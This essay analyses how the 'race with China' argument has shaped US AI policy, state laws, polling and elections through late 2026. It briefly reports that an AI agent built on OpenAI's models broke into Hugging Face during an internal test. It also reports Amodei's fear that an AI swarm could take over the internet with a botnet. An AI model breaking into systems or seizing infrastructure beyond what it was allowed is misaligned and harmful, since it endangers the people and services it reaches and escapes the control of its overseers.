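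OpenAI went further in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every policy it proposed. OpenAI said Trump's policies could help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over autocratic AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Besides complaining about state regulation, it cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, build data centres faster and increase government use of AI.

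These requests depend on the race in different ways. The copyright request fits the race argument quite well, because an American rule that made developers pay for books and articles would be a unilateral handicap if Chinese developers could use the same works for free. American authors would still bear the cost of granting it. Speeding up data centre construction, as the government was asked to do, might be sensible with or without a race. On government adoption, OpenAI was recommending that the government buy more of what OpenAI sells. China's progress might be a good reason for the Pentagon to use AI, but it is little help in deciding how much the Pentagon should pay or which company's AI it should choose.

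Altman had made a similar argument in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, as the New Yorker later reported. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but OpenAI clearly had a financial interest in making the argument.

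Anthropic continued to reach a different conclusion about the race. In September 2025 the administration was preparing to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Amodei told an audience in Washington that the sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. They all wanted the United States to win, and each company favored an approach that suited its business.

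### The White House takes it up

The government had adopted the race argument before OpenAI sent in its comments. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

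This is the unilateral-handicap argument, but R1 was poor evidence for it. R1 showed that China was close behind, but not that the order's reporting requirements had let it catch up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) calls these basic safety reporting requirements, and reporting is the kind of rule least likely to slow a developer down.

A few days later, Trump told federal officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules, building AI infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

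Much of this matched what OpenAI had asked for in March, but the company may have been telling the administration what it already believed. Trump had chosen deregulation in January, and several of his advisers had come from the companies and investment firms that had been promoting the argument. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Because people had moved directly from the industry into the White House, the argument's advocates did not need a formal submission to persuade sceptical officials.

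The new officials also changed what winning meant. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China’s". Phenomenal World (2025) links this definition to American technology companies' search for profits abroad. The new definition also helps explain why the administration was willing to sell chips to a country it called a dangerous rival.

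The case against domestic safety rules is weaker if winning the race means selling more AI than China does. A company that spends two months on testing might lose some customers, but it can win them back, and some foreign buyers might prefer a tested product. The Action Plan nonetheless kept the urgent language of a race for dominance, even though several officials around it rejected the belief in imminent AGI that had made the race seem urgent under Biden.

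By then both parties in Congress accepted that there was a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The parties still disagreed about the rules. Abiri notes that Republicans went on to warn against overregulation, while Democrats said that well-designed rules could help innovation.

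Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its AI plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One participant's remark is thin evidence about Chinese policy, but Rendall and colleagues also warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race takes hold.

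## Which AI rules passed in spite of it, and why?

Since 2025, several American AI rules have passed or stayed in force despite the race argument. The Senate refused to suspend state AI laws, and California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut passed new ones. Trump called off an order on reviewing frontier models, saying he didn't want to endanger the lead over China, but signed it twelve days later, in June 2026. The new rules on frontier models cover disclosure, audits, incident reports and early access for the government, and none of them stops a company from building such a model.

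### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Ted Cruz led an effort in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost. The important change came a day earlier, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with him. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and musicians, but she decided the exemptions were too weak. Many Republican governors and attorneys general also objected to losing their states' powers.

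A senator could agree with Cruz that America had to beat China and still vote against him. Many of the state laws at stake dealt with deepfakes, fraud or children's use of chatbots, and suspending them would have done little to help American companies train better models. Blackburn's own preemption bill, proposed in March 2026, included protections for children, creators and conservative speech. Lennett describes these additions as an attempt to overcome earlier resistance in Congress, including from Republicans.

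Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### What the states passed

Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

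SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did. It doesn't require specific safety tests or the ability to shut a model down. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, which made it harder for opponents to claim that no frontier developer could accept it. The American Edge Project was running its advertisements about China and state AI laws at the time, but the bill still passed.

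New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, cut the maximum fines and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers still have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had said that laws like the RAISE Act would open the door for China to win the race. Hochul signed the bill anyway in December 2025.

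In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a bill to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models. A federal bill introduced that July lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related safety law.

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it. CCIA had warned in 2021 that antitrust bills would harm national security. In its letter to Lamont, it instead argued that SB 5 "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

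A similar bill failed in Utah. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest companies reach. The biggest of them would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and have a child-protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use.

A state House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate.

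### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House soon wanted its own rule. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software, and banks and officials worried about how attackers might use such a model. The administration drafted an executive order that would let developers voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Federal agencies would use this lead time to look for vulnerabilities in banks, utilities and their own networks.

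The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before the ceremony he began to worry that a later administration could make the voluntary review mandatory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that he warned Trump the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped talk Trump out of signing. Musk called this false and said he had spoken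 to Trump only afterwards.

The race may not have been Trump's main reason. In *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who dislikes regulation in general can cite China against almost any rule, so Trump's public explanation can't show how much China mattered to him.

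On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes:

- The May draft let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before they released a model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The June order reduced this to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14.
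- The June order added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters of the review process must consult.

Neither change addressed Sacks's fear of a mandatory review. The May draft already said it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and the June order kept that language, as Lennett (2026) shows in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

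The shorter window partly addresses the race argument. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months that June, so a 90-day delay would have used up a third to a half of it, while a 30-day delay would use up a ninth to a sixth. But these figures exaggerate the danger. The review was voluntary and companies could keep training their next models while it took place, so the May draft posed at most a small threat to the American lead.

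Trump's reasons for changing his mind are less clear than his reasons for cancelling the ceremony. He could point to the shorter window as a concession, and the concern about cyberattacks remained. He could also sign without rejecting the race argument, since both versions began by saying that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

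Both sides criticized the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was voluntary in name only and feared that officials would use it to gain control over AI development.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

After the moratorium failed, Trump tried again to get rid of state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

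In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the order could not create. It said that states should not be able to act against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". That would turn the race argument into a legal test, and an otherwise valid state law could be struck down because it slowed American developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in June. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

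One of the draft's supporters, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She was supporting a strict federal set of rules, so she was objecting to having fifty different sets. Labour unions and AI safety groups still opposed the freeze, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

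Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass laws on privacy and child safety. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier draft, supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, still wanted changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

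OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Houchin still wanted to stay ahead of rivals, but she no longer treated safety rules as a handicap. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, she said that the public should hear about such incidents and that "innovation and guardrails" were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

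The bill still barred states from setting stricter rules in the three areas it covered. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive wherever they are stricter. The industry would lose much of what it wanted from preemption, since it would still have to follow the strictest states' rules.

Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The July bill is still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and are more sympathetic to state laws, but they will be well short of the two-thirds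 needed to override a Trump veto.

Speakers for the industry, the states and privacy advocates discussed federal preemption in Washington on December 1. None expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Why the argument failed to stop them

California offers the best evidence that modest rules are easier to pass. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that required safety testing but later signed SB 53, which required mostly disclosure. The largest developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so opponents could hardly claim that requiring them would make the country lose its lead. But Newsom had other reasons to treat the bills differently. An expert panel he appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic supported SB 53.

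Utah's bill failed even though it was modest, asked for much the same things as SB 53 and included a child-safety provision. The most obvious difference is that Democrats govern California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, and they had little reason to do what Trump wanted, while Utah's Republican senators had more. This suggests that the White House's opposition matters most where its own party holds power. The letter to Utah is weak evidence that the race argument itself persuades legislators, because a president's allies may follow his wishes whatever reasons he gives.

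Company support helps, but Connecticut passed its rules without the support of the main trade groups. Company support probably matters more for rules on frontier models, because legislators have few other sources of advice on whether a developer can comply. A company's endorsement can also be a sign that a rule requires little change from it. Anthropic, for example, was already doing most of what SB 53 requires.

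Of the allies who defeated the moratorium, Blackburn was concerned about children and musicians, and governors wanted to protect their own authority. They didn't have to agree that frontier models were dangerous. Their victory protected California's legislature from a federal ban while it was still working on SB 53, but they wouldn't necessarily support a limit on training.

Security arguments helped most with the June order. Trump could present the review as a way to protect American networks, which made it hard to argue that the review would help China. But this focus on security means the order offers little to people who want broader rules, such as those worried about fraud or unemployment. It covers models that are good at hacking, and the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which ones qualify.

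The Hugging Face break-in can't explain any of these successes, because all four state bills had passed and Trump had signed his order before OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, 2026. Concern about Mythos contributed to the order, but that concern was about what the model could do rather than damage it had already done. Since July, incidents have led to stronger bills but no federal law.

Two of those bills would allow the government to stop a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section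 Summary* (2026). Developers could lose months of work under such an order, so the race argument is stronger here than against a requirement to publish a safety plan. But the secretary could use the power only in emergencies and would have to justify using it.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it might not have applied to that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, but in late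 November it was still in committee.

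## Does the argument persuade voters?

Most American voters would like the United States to lead in AI, but when a pollster makes them choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China, more of them choose the rules. Donald Trump's most committed supporters are evenly divided.

### What the polls asked

In two surveys from 2026, pollsters put the choice directly to voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Change Research. Politico's *Poll* reports the other, which separates Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't.

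Other pollsters asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers how important Americans think it is to lead in AI. The conservative think tank American Compass (2026) let people answer that AI is not a race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, that asked about both AI guardrails and staying ahead of China.

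| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz, for Change Research | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules; the summary gives no percentage |
| Politico | Reported May 2026; 2024 Trump voters | Whether to put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China develops faster, or speed first to beat China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
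| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | How important it is for the U.S. to be "the world's leader" in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| American Compass | May 1–5, 2026; 1,000 registered voters | How important "winning the AI race" is | 50% very or somewhat; 10% not important; 25% "AI is not a race"; 15% not sure |
| Jones, on the Human Artistry Campaign | Reported March 2026; Americans | Support for AI guardrails and for leading China in technology | Guardrails more popular; the article gives no percentages |

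Voters can think American leadership in AI is important without being willing to give up safety rules for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, and concluded that the public shared the White House's competitive view. RAND did not ask what respondents would sacrifice to stay ahead. Change Research asked voters about this in March 2025, and most wanted both to keep the American lead and to have stricter rules at home, even if the rules made American companies less competitive.

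Older Americans are keener than younger ones on both American leadership and AI regulation, which shows that the two wishes are compatible. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 or over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, nearly nine in ten people aged 65 or over wanted AI regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with two-thirds of those under 30 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

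American Compass got a cooler response to the race partly because it let people reject the idea. The full answer read "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", and a quarter of voters chose it. Pew offered no such answer, and 77 percent of its respondents said that leading was at least somewhat important. (American Compass's own summary puts the share who think winning is important at 54 percent, but its chart and text say 50.)

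Answers to even the direct questions are hard to interpret. Someone who picks stricter rules "even if" China gets ahead may not care about the American lead, or may doubt that the rules would end it. Many people don't think the United States is ahead at all. Pew found that 36 percent believe China is more advanced in AI and only 12 percent believe the United States is. "Stricter rules" is also vague, and a voter who chooses them may be thinking of chatbots for children, not a pause in training. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Americans "don’t actually want to shut the whole thing down".

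Several poll sponsors wanted a particular answer. The Human Artistry Campaign represents people whose work AI threatens, and American Compass campaigns for a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours slower development, found that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it for security reasons.

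Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) surveyed Republican voters, asking whether AI models should go through a safety review like the one for new medicines or whether the government should have to approve them as safe before release. Half chose the first and 41 percent the second, but the only other option was "neither".

### Republicans and the China warning

Republicans are more receptive to the race argument than Democrats. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Yet Change Research found that more Republicans want AI regulation than oppose it, even when the question mentions losing the lead to China. According to Politico, only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out and let the market decide.

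Mentioning China seems to reduce Republican support for regulation somewhat. The Fox News question did not mention China, and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public first. Politico's question about China produced a tie among MAGA voters and a modest majority among other Trump voters. The polls differ in other ways too, so the China warning may explain only part of the gap.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, measured the change more directly in an undated survey by asking the same people twice. At first, 19 percent wanted policies that allow rapid AI development and 66 percent wanted limits. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent wanted the fastest possible development and 50 percent still wanted limits. The shift is large, but people who hear a warning and then the same question again can guess which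 answer the pollster wants.

An experiment that shows the warning to a random half of respondents would avoid this problem, but none appears to have tested how the China argument affects support for domestic AI rules. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes the closest experiment. The researchers randomly assigned some Americans to read that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The message barely changed their views on military AI spending or cooperation with China, whereas a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for the spending. The researchers didn't ask about regulation, and they ran the experiment years before ChatGPT.

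*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment in seven countries, which varied the features of proposed AI rules but did not test a warning about China. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is weak evidence of what Beijing will do, but the Chinese public doesn't seem to be demanding an unregulated race either.

American Compass also found that voters can be hostile to China without thinking in terms of a race. About 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Among people who opposed at least some sales, fewer than a fifth chose the race for AI leadership as the best reason. Those who wanted a complete ban most often said that AI is dangerous and would be especially dangerous in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party.

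### What the industry told voters

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. It had warned that laws like New York's RAISE Act would help China win the AI race. The group raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). One of its first ads backed Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas primary. The ad mentioned "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China but did not mention AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

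The group planned to talk mostly about other things. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy of raising issues that move voters, such as jobs and immigration, even if the ads never mention AI. Groups on both sides of the AI debate did this. One AI-funded ad praised an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

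The choice suggests the group's strategists did not expect the race argument to win many votes outside Republican primaries. They may also have feared that mentioning AI would remind voters that they dislike it. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same approach successfully in 2024, running ads that did not mention cryptocurrency.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 percent to 35. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the group's ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and the source of his donations.

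The result provides almost no evidence about whether the race argument persuades voters. Supporters of AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Lasher, who also wanted to restrain the industry, had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores may even have gained from the attacks. He was far from the lead when they started, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that becoming the industry's first target had helped him.

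### The November midterms

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, who blamed her party's AI message and said that "‘beat China’ did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

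Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent considered them a "major" factor. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

But data centres also raise electricity bills and take up land, so people may vote against them for reasons unrelated to competition with China. The election was also mainly about other subjects. CBS News (2026) called it a referendum on Trump, with voters angry about the economy, tariffs and military action against Iran. Republicans would probably have lost many of these seats whatever they said about AI. The China argument didn't save those seats, but the results don't show that it hurt Republicans.

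The AI groups' election records are just as hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First, its Anthropic-backed rival, spent more, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In one close race, Leading the Future and a linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost.

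### Why officials listen anyway

Officials in Washington clearly take the argument more seriously than most voters do. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there is an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is an exaggeration, since some AI rules have passed despite the argument.

Polls before the November election showed that people were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decide their votes, according to HR NEWS. A legislator can therefore vote against a popular AI rule with little risk of losing votes. The companies the rule affects care far more about it and remember how legislators voted. The election may have changed this a little, though a politician can satisfy voters by opposing a local data centre and still vote against safety testing.

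Donors also find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans will have 44 seats in January, so they can block a bill even if three of them defect. Supporters of the race argument therefore need to persuade only 41 senators, not the whole country, and Republican senators answer to the voters who are most open to it.

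Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Bores had warned that the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). But Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending.

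Money can't explain everything. Axios reporters found that senior Biden administration officials kept bringing AI conversations back to China, months before Leading the Future existed. People responsible for defence and intelligence have reason to dwell on a rival's progress. They also attend classified briefings, but there is no public evidence of how these have affected decisions on AI rules.

Fear of blame probably matters too, though it is equally hard to document. Opponents can blame a senator who votes for a strict rule if China then takes the lead. But if the senator helps block the rule and a model later causes a disaster, most of the blame will fall on the company that built it.

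## What happened when AI companies themselves asked to slow down?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development if necessary. In September, several of the companies' chief executives backed a slowdown. Trump answered with the race argument, and Beijing accused the Americans of trying to hold China back. The executives' appeal is a useful but flawed test of whether the race argument serves only to protect the industry, because if it did, it should have lost force once the industry's leaders asked for restraint.

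### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They included senior executives and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

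The employees wanted Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Verification methods are an obvious example. The employees weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and the race argument largely doesn't apply to their request, because the United States could prepare for a joint slowdown without losing any of its lead.

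OpenAI endorsed the letter in equally conditional terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies themselves as facing a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to those that don't.

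### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI was now helping to build its successors, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

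He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei called some of this "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
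3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support too. Garekar doesn't list Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the supporters, although some of his employees had signed the July letter.

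Musk's support was weaker than it first appeared. He said Amodei was right, but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases but not the development of the next model. The companies' one firm promise, to admit evaluators, wouldn't necessarily slow training either. The steps that would slow them down depended on other companies and on governments.

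Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from remotely using data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

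These demands follow from the size of the lead. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but David Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months. If the United States lost a year and China lost no time, China would end up three to six months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) notes that Amodei concedes the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. To get his extra year without losing the lead, he needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

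Like ChinaTalk, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing AI development in the US would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies build on American models. The size of this effect is uncertain, and Amodei didn't want to rely on it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard says Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard also asks why we should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

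### Washington's reply

Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country kept its edge over China.

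On September 14, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who was speaking at a conference. Huang had dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. Nvidia stood to lose from both halves of Amodei's plan, since it sells chips to American developers and wanted to sell more to China.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question as proof of bad faith, but it could equally be a reason to take the executives seriously. Neither inference is strong, because Amodei's three steps would not obviously bankrupt Anthropic.

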